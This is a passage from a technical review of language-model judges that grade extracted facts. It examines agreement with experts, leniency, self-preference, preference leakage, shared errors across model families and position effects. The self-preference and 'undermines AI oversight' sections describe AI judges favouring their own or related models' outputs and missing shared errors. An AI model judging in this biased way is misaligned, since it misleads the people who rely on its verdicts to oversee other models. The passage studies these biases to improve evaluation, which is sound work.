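The judge agreed with the clinicians' final labels on up to 92.7% of statements. Chung and colleagues compare this with the clinicians' best agreement with each other, 88.5%, and suggest that the system is better at fact-checking than the average clinician. This comparison has two problems. The final labels come from a majority vote with further review of difficult cases, so an individual clinician would probably also agree with them more often than with a colleague. The two figures also cover different kinds of statement. According to *Artificial Authority*, a review of language-model judges in healthcare (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues,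 2026), the 92.7% is for sentences, and the judge's best result on claims was 88.8%, almost the same as the clinicians' 88.5% on claims.

Llama 3.1 70B also wrote half of the summaries and split the text into claims, so it was not a hold-out judge for its own summaries even in the weak sense.

The clinicians disagreed most about possible errors. On the 3,402 statements that at least one clinician labelled "not supported", agreement was only 31% to 34%. Selecting statements this way lowers the figure, because it excludes those that all three accepted. When two clinicians agree and the third doesn't, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which is 33%. The average was close to that, which suggests that all three rarely agreed that a statement was unsupported. This disagreement limits how closely a judge can match the clinicians on these statements.

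### Counting relations in biomedical papers

Biomedical relation extraction seems to be an exception, as the judges did very poorly on it. Laskar and colleagues tested eight judges on the output of four older extractors, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. The judges were small or inexpensive models, most of them from 2024. Only GPT-4o mini scored above 50% on any dataset, with 48%, 59% and 53% on the three tested.

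These percentages show how often the judge exactly matched the human counts for a text, both of the relations the extractor had found and of those that were correct. They don't show how often a judge is right about a single relation. A judge that grades every relation correctly but counts nine relations instead of ten gets no credit for that text. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right about 95% of relations would grade all ten relations in a text correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

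The judges struggled partly because the extractor's output was often loosely formatted prose. When a newer extractor, GPT-4 Turbo, returned its relations as structured JSON, all the judges did better. Laskar and colleagues put the average gain at about 15%. In their detailed results, the gain is about 23 percentage points on a dataset covering chemicals and diseases, but only about four on each of the other two datasets.

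The judges also had the gold relations, so they only had to match two lists and count. The low scores are therefore not evidence for or against grading from the text alone.

Laskar and colleagues ran one small test without the gold relations, using GPT-4o on the chemical and disease texts. Its counts had a root mean squared error of about 1.5 relations with structured output and 3.2 without. GPT-4o mini, given the gold relations, had an error of 0.7 with structured output. Some of that gap may not reflect how well the judge read the texts, because the human counts follow the gold relations. If a text supports a relation that the gold standard leaves out, a judge without the list would count it as correct, which would raise its measured error.

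### What separates high from low agreement

| Facts | Judge | Evidence shown | Assessors | People with each other | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 climate triples | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cited paragraph | 3 people with related PhDs | 95–96% | 95–96%; 97.7% with the majority |
| 300 Portuguese product triples | 6 models, best result from Sabiá 3.1 | One sentence | 10 people familiar with knowledge graphs | Not measured | Rank correlation up to 0.49 |
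| 500 Luxembourgish sentences with entity labels | 7 models, best results from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | The sentence | 2 native-speaker students | 83% | 81% |
| 7 parts of about 500 Russian court decisions | GPT-4.1 mini | Full decision | 5 people, most with legal training | Intraclass correlation 0.70–0.86 | Correlation 0.38 |
| 13,290 statements about patients | Llama 3.1 70B | Facts retrieved from the record | 25 clinicians, 3 per statement | 67–89% | Up to 93% with the final labels |
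| Relations in 1,850 biomedical texts | 8 small models | Text and gold relations | Annotators from an earlier study | Not reported | Both counts right in 29–59% of texts |

These studies differ in so many ways that the table can't show which difference matters most. The climate study has the highest agreement, but it also has short evidence, a simple question and very few wrong triples. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

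Explicit evidence helps if it contains the information needed for the judgment. Genovese and colleagues report that the judge in the hospital study agreed more with the clinicians when the search program retrieved more facts and used more advanced search methods. But more text isn't always better. GPT-4.1 mini did badly even with the entire court decision, perhaps because it had to compare seven long extracts with a long document.

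A written rubric also helps. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, graded answers to medical questions from 0 to 3. Its grades differed from a clinician's by an average of 1.20 points with the first prompt, 0.94 with worked examples and 0.62 with written scoring guidelines. The experts in the immune-checkpoint study also agreed much more often once they had a rubric. Worked examples are less reliable. In the Portuguese study, they improved the correlation for whole triples in four of the six models but lowered it in the other two.

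Grading one fact at a time makes the task easier for people. Clinicians agreed on claims more often than on sentences, by about four points for the model-written summaries and seven for the doctors' own. Nearly 20% of the doctors' sentences were too vague or incomplete to be true or false, compared with 0.4% of the claims drawn from the same text. But the judge did better on sentences (92.7%) than on claims (88.8%), possibly because a sentence carries context that a short claim or a triple loses.

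How much specialist knowledge an assessor needs depends on the question. The climate annotators needed little, because they only had to compare a triple with a paragraph. Specialist knowledge probably matters more for deciding whether an extract captures a judge's legal reasoning, and a Luxembourgish label is hard to check without knowing the language. A specialist model won't necessarily work as the judge. Laskar and colleagues tried BioMistral, a model trained on biomedical text, but left it out of the results because it couldn't follow the judging instructions well enough.

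How impressive an agreement rate is depends on the share of wrong facts. A judge that accepted every climate triple would disagree with the majority on only 49 to 72 of the 1,000, and Gemini disagreed on 23. A judge that rejected every Luxembourgish sentence would be wrong about 182 of the 500, and GPT-5 was wrong about 95. Raw agreement was 97.7% for Gemini and 81% for GPT-5, but both made about half as many errors as a judge that gives every item the same verdict, or fewer.

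### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges that agree with human assessors equally often can make opposite mistakes. A lenient judge leaves false facts in the collection, while a strict one removes correct ones. The same model can be lenient under one prompt and strict under another.

Acharya and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash both to score their climate triples and to filter them, with a different prompt for each task. In the annotated sample, the human majority accepted 79% of the triples that the filter rejected. The filter rejected 16% of the triples that reached it in the full run. At that rate, its decisions would differ from the majority's on roughly 90 of the 1,000 triples, so the 97.7% agreement must be for the scoring prompt.

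This would be hard to predict from the prompts' wording. Both prompts let the judge use its own knowledge to fill in missing names, and the filter's prompt accepts anything the paragraph clearly implies. But only the filter's prompt gives each entity's type, which may have led the judge to reject triples whose types looked wrong. Agreement measured with one prompt doesn't carry over to another, even for the same model and the same triples.

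Some strictness comes from missing context. The filter rejected a triple that listed CLM4.0, a land-surface model, as a component of the climate model FIO-ESM v2.0. The quoted passage described the upgrade to CLM4.0 but didn't name FIO-ESM. According to the paper, annotators who read the surrounding text accepted the triple, although the annotation instructions mention only the cited paragraph. The hospital judge also lacked context when it judged the doctors' summaries, which it often labelled "not supported". The doctors had talked to the patients and could see notes from other wards, but the dataset contained mainly intensive-care notes and some test reports.

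A judge can also count correct annotations as errors. Some sentences in the Luxembourgish sample contained no names and so correctly had no labels. The students had agreed on 60 of these, and Gemma 3 27B rejected every one, apparently because it treated the absence of labels as a mistake. GPT-5 judged almost all of these sentences correctly but rejected every approved sentence with a label in the "other name" category, the vaguest of the five. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 52 of the 71 approved sentences that named a person.

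The instructions may have contributed, since Plum and colleagues told the judge to be decisive and to discard any sentence with a wrong or missing label. They were willing to lose good sentences because they had far more than they needed.

Judges are often lenient toward facts that sound plausible. Acharya and colleagues warn that they may accept relations that sound right but that the text never states. In an example from the Portuguese study, the sentence said that a set of framed pictures was available in a larger size if the customer asked for it, but the triple kept only "available" and "larger size". A judge gave this triple 5 out of 5 on every question. Regino and colleagues present it as a case of high agreement, so the human annotator presumably scored it highly too. The omission is harmless on a shopping site, but a triple could lose the condition in "may prolong survival in some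 patients" the same way, and there it would matter.

An average score can hide a judge's errors because overly lenient and overly harsh judgments partly cancel out. For court decisions, GPT-4.1 mini judged the extracted applicable laws too leniently and the extracted rulings too harshly. Reporting sensitivity and specificity for each type of fact avoids this problem.

How much strictness is acceptable depends on the use. According to the scoring prompt's labels, the climate filter removed about 1,230 wrong triples and 3,342 correct ones. The human majority judged 625 of the 631 sampled triples that survived the whole pipeline (99%) to be correct. Someone who needs a clean graph might accept losing that many correct triples, but the filter's rejection rate would be a very poor estimate of the extractor's error rate.

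### Artificial errors and real ones

Because extractors' real mistakes are scarce, researchers often test judges on errors the researchers create themselves. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?*, did this with GraphJudge, a system in which GPT-4o mini extracts triples and a small model, Llama 2 7B, filters them. To train the judge, they took correct triples and replaced the object of each with a random entity from the same graph. They then gave the judge the source document with a correct or altered triple and asked whether the triple was true.

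GraphJudge judged more than 90% of new triples altered in the same way correctly on two datasets based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o and other models without this training did considerably worse.

The results on real extractor output were less consistent. Huang and colleagues compared the final graph with a gold standard, using an F1 score based on similarity of meaning. Filtering with GraphJudge raised the score from 0.420 to 0.580 on one of the Wikipedia datasets, but only from 0.717 to 0.728 on a set of scientific abstracts. Filtering the abstracts with the untrained Llama 2 lowered the score from 0.717 to 0.670.

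A random replacement is usually easy to spot. If we replace the object of (CESM2, has component, CAM6) with another entity from the same paper, we might get (CESM2, has component, rainfall). A judge can reject this without understanding the passage, because rainfall isn't a component of anything. Extractors tend to make subtler mistakes. They reverse a relation, leave out a condition or choose too strong a verb. Huang and colleagues give the example of a document that links a protein to better outcomes for patients, from which a model extracts the right subject and object but overstates the relation as "cured".

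Other medical results fit this pattern. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, researchers wrote 35 answers to patients' questions that sounded plausible but contradicted the scientific consensus. Five early models, including Llama 3 70B, judged the answers and caught almost every one. When the same models judged whether ordinary answers left out something important, they matched the clinicians' labels only 68% of the time.

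Training on human verdicts may transfer better than training on random replacements. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on human counts for 500 texts about chemicals and diseases, then tested it on texts about drugs and their targets. The share of texts with both counts right rose from 62% to 76%. This judge was given the gold relations, so the result may not apply to judges without them.

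Artificial errors are useful as a minimum test, since a judge that misses obvious errors is unlikely to catch subtle ones. They are more informative if they imitate the extractor's mistakes, for example by swapping a subject and object of the same type, deleting "may", or using a different number from the same passage. But measuring how many real errors the judge catches requires a sample of real errors.

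## Self-preference and shared errors: what a hold-out judge removes

A judge may miss more of an extractor's errors when the two models are closely related. A model that grades its own triples may favour them, and even a model from another company may misread the same sentences that the extractor misread. A hold-out judge mostly solves the first problem but only partly the second.

### Favouritism and deserved high marks

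A judge shows self-preference if it grades its own output, or its model family's, more favourably than the output deserves. High marks alone don't show this, because a model that accepts 95% of its own triples and 85% of another extractor's may be the better extractor.

Wrong triples are more informative, since none of them deserves to pass. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use this idea to define a ratio:

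$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own wrong outputs that the judge accepts}}{\text{share of unrelated models' wrong outputs that the judge accepts}}$$

Suppose people have found 50 wrong triples from each of two unrelated extractors. One extractor then acts as judge and accepts 15 of its own wrong triples (30%) and 10 of the other's (20%), a ratio of 1.5. A judge that accepts wrong triples from both extractors at the same rate has a ratio of 1, however high that rate is.

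### Recognition, familiar wording and bare triples

An early explanation for self-preference was that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) studied this with three models. All three could tell their own texts from others more than half the time. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at this, the models' self-preference rose or fell in proportion.

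Another explanation for self-preference is familiar wording. A language model tends to assign a high probability to text like its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If this explanation is right, a judge will favour any text that reads like its own, whoever wrote it.

A bare triple contains little that could trigger either mechanism. For example, (nivolumab, targets, PD-1) has no tone, sentence rhythm or formatting, and the two names usually come from the passage. The extractor does choose the relation, so a judge might prefer "inhibits" to "reduces the activity of" because it would have chosen "inhibits" itself. The judge sees more of the extractor's style if it is also shown the extractor's explanation or a sentence the extractor wrote to express the triple, so it makes sense to leave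 out the explanation and turn triples into sentences with a fixed template. These are inferences from the mechanisms, since none of the experiments below used bare triples.

A model's understanding of a passage doesn't depend on style. If it misreads "may prolong survival" as "prolongs survival" when extracting, it will probably make the same mistake when judging. It will then accept its own error even if it can't recognise its own wording.

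### Tests that control for quality

Pombal and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to grading single facts. Twelve models produced answers, and the same twelve judged whether each answer met one criterion at a time, yes or no. A program could determine the truth in every case. In the first task, the criteria were instructions such as "no commas". In the second, the judge had to decide whether a piece of code would pass a particular test. These are the self-preference ratios for seven of the judges:

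| Judge | Following instructions | Passing code tests | Judge's accuracy on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 65% |

On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only the ratios for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so it could easily be due to chance. Most of the ratios for code were significant.

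GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high partly because it was the most accurate judge. It very rarely accepted failing code from unrelated models, and dividing by a very small rate gives a large ratio. If GPT-5 misunderstood a task when writing the code, it probably misunderstood the task again when predicting whether the code would pass, so it may have been unable to see the errors it missed. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty and judge quality. Controlling for difficulty doesn't rule out this explanation, though, because two tasks can be equally hard while only one contains the point that GPT-5 misunderstood.

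In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tried to separate favouritism from poor judging. They looked at comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's. A judge might vote for its own worse answer only because the question is too hard and it is guessing. So they replaced the judge's answer with an equally weak one from another model and ran the comparison again. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the substitute, the first vote wasn't favouritism.

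Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers are dated, but the control changed the results substantially. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 33.5% of its vote to its own wrong answers and 7.6 points more to the substitutes. About half of the self-preference results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined lost their statistical significance. Their introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, although the abstract seems to use the same figure for the share covered by the results that remain significant.

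Some self-preference remained after the control. On a set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the surplus was about zero for the smallest two and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter version, so self-preference isn't only a weakness of small models.

Even this surplus may come from a repeated error rather than favouritism. The substitute is also wrong, but it may be wrong in a different way, and a judge that repeats its original error will rate that error above a different one. Both causes let wrong triples through, but they need different remedies. Hiding who wrote a triple, or rewording it, might stop a judge from recognising its own output, but it won't help if the judge has misread the passage.

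### Extractors trained on the judge's output

A judge and an extractor can come from different developers and still be closely related, because developers often train small models on text written by larger ones. For example, someone might have GPT write 30,000 sets of triples, train a small Mistral model on them, and then use GPT to judge the Mistral model's output.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*, using chatbot answers and models from 2024. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers in pairs.

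The preference leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose a student trained on GPT-4o's answers beats its rival 62% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 38% of the time with Gemini as judge. The average is 50%, and 62% is 24% higher than 50%, so the student's score is 24%. The published score is the mean of the two students' scores in a pair.

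With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score depended on how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| The training data came from | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge (such as GPT-4o when GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (such as GPT-4o when GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

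When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers and judges, the score was close to zero for both student models, so the effect was not universal.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students' text, identifying it correctly between 30% and 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. A small classifier trained for the purpose reached 82%. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting had almost as large an effect, and changing the wording had a smaller one. The score was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

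This suggests that leakage through style should be small for triples, which have hardly any style and are mostly right or wrong. But a student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. If the teacher often drops "may" from a claim, the student will probably learn to drop it, and the teacher, as judge, will probably accept the result.

How the extractor learned from the judge also matters. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt, without any training, gave a score of −2.7%. So an extractor that follows a few worked examples from the judge's model is less of a concern than one trained on thousands of them.

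### Errors that models share across families

Two models can make the same mistake even if neither learned from the other. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the models may learn to misread sentences in the same ways and repeat the same false claims. Given the invented sentence "We could not rule out an effect of gene A on gene B," an extractor could overlook "could not rule out" and output (gene A, affects, gene B). A judge could then accept the triple because the sentence contains both genes and the word "effect". The extractor might also add a popular misconception from its training data, and a judge given no evidence would confirm the misconception if it had learned it too.

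Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models share mistakes and whether this affects their verdicts. Their measure builds on error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model's answer is right or wrong.

If two models are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently, they should both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they are instead both right on 87% and both wrong on 7%, the observed agreement is 94% and the error consistency is 0.67. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that a model gives to each answer.

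Nine judges assessed how 39 models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had to decide whether each answer was correct without seeing a reference answer. A multiple-choice version of the same questions showed how accurate the models were and which mistakes they shared.

Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because accurate models agree on the correct answers. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41%. The pattern also held for pairs of models from different families.

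Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared mistakes could produce it without any preference for similar models. A judge with no reference has to compare each answer with what it has learned, so it will give too high a score to a model that has learned the same errors.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. The study doesn't show whether newer models continue this trend, but if they do, it will become harder to find a judge whose errors are independent of the extractor's.

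The results probably overstate the problem for a judge that reads the source passage, because it can rely less on what it learned in training. But the passage doesn't help when both models misread it.

### Why a worse filter can report a higher accuracy

Suppose an extractor produces 100 triples, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Two judges each accept 95% of the right ones, or 85.5 on average. The first judge makes different mistakes from the extractor and accepts two of the wrong triples. The second shares many of the extractor's misreadings and accepts six.

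| | Judge with separate errors | Judge with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right triples accepted | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Wrong triples accepted | 2 | 6 |
| All triples accepted (the reported accuracy) | 87.5% | 91.5% |
| Share of accepted triples that are right | 97.7% | 93.4% |

Accuracy appears higher with the second judge because that judge misses more errors. Someone who chose the judge with the higher figure would get the worse filter and three times as many wrong triples in the database.

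The second judge's figure is also closer to the true precision of 90%, but only by coincidence, because the six wrong triples it accepts slightly outnumber the 4.5 right ones it rejects. A judge can therefore estimate a collection's accuracy quite well while being bad at finding the errors in it.

Agreement with experts understates the difference between the two judges. The first agrees with a perfect expert on 93.5% of triples and has a specificity of 80%, while the second agrees on 89.5% and has a specificity of 40%.

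### Family checks from 2026

Several recent studies had a judge grade output from its own family and checked for favouritism. Most found little or none.

*WILDTRACE* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions about long documents such as accident reports and novels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Plus scored the answers against a list of required points. Compared with the other two judges' average, the Qwen judge scored Qwen models' answers 4.06 points lower and the remaining answers 3.88 points lower. It was therefore slightly stricter overall but did not favour its own family. Removing it would have changed no model's score by more than 1.8 points. The paper gives no such comparison for the Claude and Gemini judges, although models from those two families took the top two places.

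*SciGen-Verifier* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, a model from ByteDance's Seed family, to judge instructions for correcting faulty scientific diagrams. The judge agreed with human experts on 94.3% of outputs from Seed models and 94.8% of outputs from other models. Similar agreement rates don't entirely rule out favouritism, because the judge could be too lenient with one group and too strict with the other. But when the researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-5 mini, the ranking of the five models stayed the same and Seed-2.0-Pro's score fell by only 0.65 points.

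The same comparison also tests for preference leakage, although it wasn't designed to. The researchers had trained their own model, SciGen-Verifier-8B, on responses from Seed-2.0-Pro, which belongs to the same family as the Seed judge. When GPT-5 mini was the judge instead, SciGen-Verifier-8B's score fell by only 0.35 points, from 57.42 to 57.07.

In *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), two judges checked whether answers to everyday questions left out important warnings. GPT-5.6 Luna was stricter than Qwen3.8 Flash with all five models tested, and the gap was largest for its relative GPT-6 Luna. Results from actual extraction are similar but rest on less evidence. In the immune-checkpoint study, DeepSeek-V3 did not favour DeepSeek's triples, but it judged only about a dozen triples per extractor. *LeMat-Synth* found a substantial preference in one of four judges.

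These findings seem to conflict with the high ratios for code. One likely reason is that the judges in the three studies with little favouritism had an answer key: a list of required points, a reference correction or a list of warnings. A judge's own beliefs matter less when it has a key, but the judges of code had to work out the answer themselves. A judge that checks a triple against a passage is somewhere in between, because the passage contains the answer but the judge still has to interpret it.

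### What each sense of "hold-out" removes

| Problem | Different model, same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours its own text | Removed | Removed |
| The judge favours its family's style | Remains | Removed, unless the extractor learned from that family |
| The judge shares its family's misreadings | Partly remains | Reduced |
| The judge shares misreadings common to most models | Remains | Remains |
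| The judge is too lenient or too strict with everyone | Remains | Remains |

A hold-out in the weak sense, such as the Gemini model that judged another Gemini model's climate triples, at least doesn't grade its own output, but it may still have learned from much of the same data as the extractor. Li and colleagues' results suggest that leakage depends on how closely models within a family are related, as the leakage score was 8.9% for closely related models and 2.8% for more distantly related ones.

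The strict sense is better, but developers rarely publish their training data, so we often can't tell whether a model from one company learned from the output of another company's model. An extractor trained for the project is easier to check, because the project's records should show which model wrote the training examples.

Even a strict hold-out judge can be badly calibrated. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had five judges grade answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, and never let a judge grade a model from its own provider. Four were still more lenient than the native-speaking experts, by 2.01 to 6.56 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 was 1.12 points stricter. All five had the most trouble with criteria that relied on unstated cultural knowledge, which looks like a weakness shared across model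 families.

The design may exaggerate the judges' leniency. An expert listed the errors in each answer, and the judges decided whether each listed error was present. A judge could therefore miss a listed error but could not get credit for finding one the expert had missed. Only one expert graded each answer, so an unusually strict expert would also make the judges look lenient.

### Whether a panel adds independence

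Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 95% of right triples and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. With the same 90 right and 10 wrong triples, a majority vote accepts about 89 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones, which is better than any judge alone. Requiring all three to accept a triple accepts almost no wrong ones, but keeps only about 77 of the right ones.

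If all three judges misread the same two wrong triples, both rules accept those two. Adding a fourth or fifth judge that also misreads them doesn't change the result. Real panels fall between these cases. When BLADE's three judges were unanimous and confident, they were wrong about 5% of the time, many times the rate expected from independent judges.

Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from five families was at least as accurate as each judge alone and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The quality of the judges contributed more to this result than the variety of families. Adding a weak judge just because it comes from another company may therefore not help much.

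A panel's agreement can also mislead. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared its reasoning with the court's and rated how thorough each step was. Krippendorff's alpha, a kappa-like measure of agreement, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and only 0.09 among the students. But the LLM judges' scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges follow a pattern that models share rather than human judgment.

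This warning is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time on a scale up to 5. Their alpha is low partly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, which is another case of the kappa paradox. The average of three such ratings is also a noisy standard. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is less poor than it looks. The judges also agreed no better than the students on whether the analyses were concise, with an alpha of 0.08 against 0.11.

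GPT-5.5 belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, whose output it graded, but it matched the students best of all the judges. Its average score for thoroughness was within 0.01 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.7, from another family, was 0.26 points stricter.

The voting rule determines how much harm one biased judge can do. Cahyono counts a warning as missing only if both judges mark it absent, and argues that this limits self-preference. The rule stops one judge from being unfairly harsh on its own, but a judge that favoured related models could mark their missing warnings as present, and the other judge could not overrule it. GPT-5.6 Luna was harsher on its relative, so this probably didn't affect the results. For triples, requiring every judge to accept protects better, because a biased judge can't let a wrong triple through by itself.

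A small set of triples that people have marked as wrong can show whether a panel of judges is worth using. If three judges each miss 10 of 50 wrong triples but never all miss the same one, their errors differ enough for a panel to help. If all three miss the same 10, one judge would work just as well.

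## Position, batch size and other effects of presentation

A judge may give a different verdict on the same fact and evidence if the item is moved within the prompt, the list of grades is reversed, or more triples are added to the prompt. Choosing a hold-out judge doesn't prevent this, because these effects don't depend on which model produced the fact.

### Comparing two outputs and the swap test

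Position effects are easiest to see when a judge compares two things. Suppose it reads a passage with two lists of triples, one from extractor A and one from extractor B, and picks the better list. If it picks A's list when A comes first and B's list when the order is swapped, its choice depended on position.

The swap test runs every comparison in both orders and counts the changes. Here are invented results for 100 passages:

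| | B first: judge picks A | B first: judge picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A first: judge picks A | 40 | 22 |
| A first: judge picks B | 8 | 30 |

The judge changed its choice on 30 passages when the two lists were swapped. It picked whichever list came first on 22 of them and whichever came second on the other 8. Extractor A wins 62 to 38 when its list always comes first but loses 48 to 52 when it comes second, so the winner in a study that used only one order could depend on which order it used.

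The gap between 22 and 8 indicates a position effect. A judge that was guessing would also change its choice often, but about equally in both directions. Running the same order twice shows how many changes are due to chance.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) showed six open-weight judges 35 pairs of German hospital discharge summaries in both orders. In each pair, a person had written one summary and a Qwen model the other, and four clinicians had compared them on five criteria. The share of choices that reversed when the order changed ranged from 17% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to 34% for MedGemma 27B, a model with medical training. MedGemma agreed with the clinicians' majority 54% of the time when the human summary came first and 30% when it came second.

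After the human summary was moved from first to second place, MedGemma switched its choice to the model-written summary in 32% of comparisons and to the human one in 2%. Pakull and colleagues interpret this as a preference for model-written text. But a judge that changes its choice after a swap has picked the same position both times, so MedGemma seems to have picked the first summary twice in those 32%. A preference for model-written text would show up in the comparisons where the judge kept its choice.

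### Ranking the outputs of several extractors

Five outputs can appear in 120 orders, so a single swap no longer covers them all. *TextMineX* (Zhou, Solmaz and colleagues, 2025) had judges rank five extractors on reports about landmine clearance in Cambodia. Each judge saw a piece of text, the permitted entity and relation types, and all five outputs, but no reference triples. The researchers averaged each judge's rankings over the texts and compared the result with a ranking based on 1,095 triples that a person had checked.

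They used three prompts. The basic one gave the ranking criteria. The "fair" one also told the judge to evaluate each output independently and ignore its position. The third had the same wording as the fair prompt, but a program shuffled the outputs. These are the Spearman correlations between the two rankings:

| Judge | Basic | Fair | Fair and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
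| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that position skews the rankings and that shuffling largely solves the problem for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their figures support this only weakly. Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from the fair wording, which also changed the criteria by adding a heavy penalty for invented relations. With five extractors, the rise from 0.9 to 1.0 means that two neighbours in the ranking swapped places, and the best two extractors were almost tied, with reference scores of 93.24 and 93.13.

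The paper attributes Llama 3.1's lack of improvement to persistent position bias. But shuffling gives every extractor its share of the favored positions, so the correlation probably stays at 0.4 for another reason, such as the model misinterpreting the triples.

The test may also have favoured GPT-4o, which was both a judge and one of the extractors. The reference triples came from the outputs of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which may help explain why these two extractors ranked highest.

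A judge can produce a perfect overall ranking and still choose poorly on individual texts. When Zhou and colleagues combined the outputs that GPT-4o had ranked first, the result scored 83.93, below the 93.24 that Llama 3 70B achieved alone.

### Scoring instead of comparing

Grading each output separately keeps rival outputs out of the prompt. To see how the format affects judges, Pakull and colleagues also had them score summaries from 1 to 5 and flag errors in letters to cancer patients. They measured agreement with Gwet's coefficient, an alternative to kappa that holds up better when nearly all the labels are the same:

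| Format | Judges with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring from 1 to 5 | 0.62–0.87 | 0.80 and 0.96 (two datasets) |
| Comparing two summaries | 0.20–0.50 | 0.78 |
| Flagging errors | 0.52–0.88 | 0.89 |

Agreement with the clinicians appears by far the lowest when judges compare texts, but the coefficient used for scoring gives partial credit for near misses. When only exact matches count, scoring does worse than comparing. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the judges closest to the clinicians, gave a different score from theirs in 57% of cases and picked a different winner in 42%. A five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than picking a winner, and the audit used different texts for each format, so it can't establish which format is more reliable.

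It does show that a judge's results in one format are a poor guide to its results in another. Flagging errors is the format closest to grading triples, and in that format the judges found between 13% and 90% of the serious errors. The judge that found 90% raised so many false alarms that it agreed with the clinicians least.

### The order of the grades

A prompt for grading a single triple still has to list the possible grades. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this makes grading similar to a multiple-choice question, in which a judge may favour certain positions in the list. They tested six open-weight judges on a five-point scale, listing the grades in ten different orders so that each grade appeared twice in every position. Without a position effect, a judge would pick each position 20% of the time.

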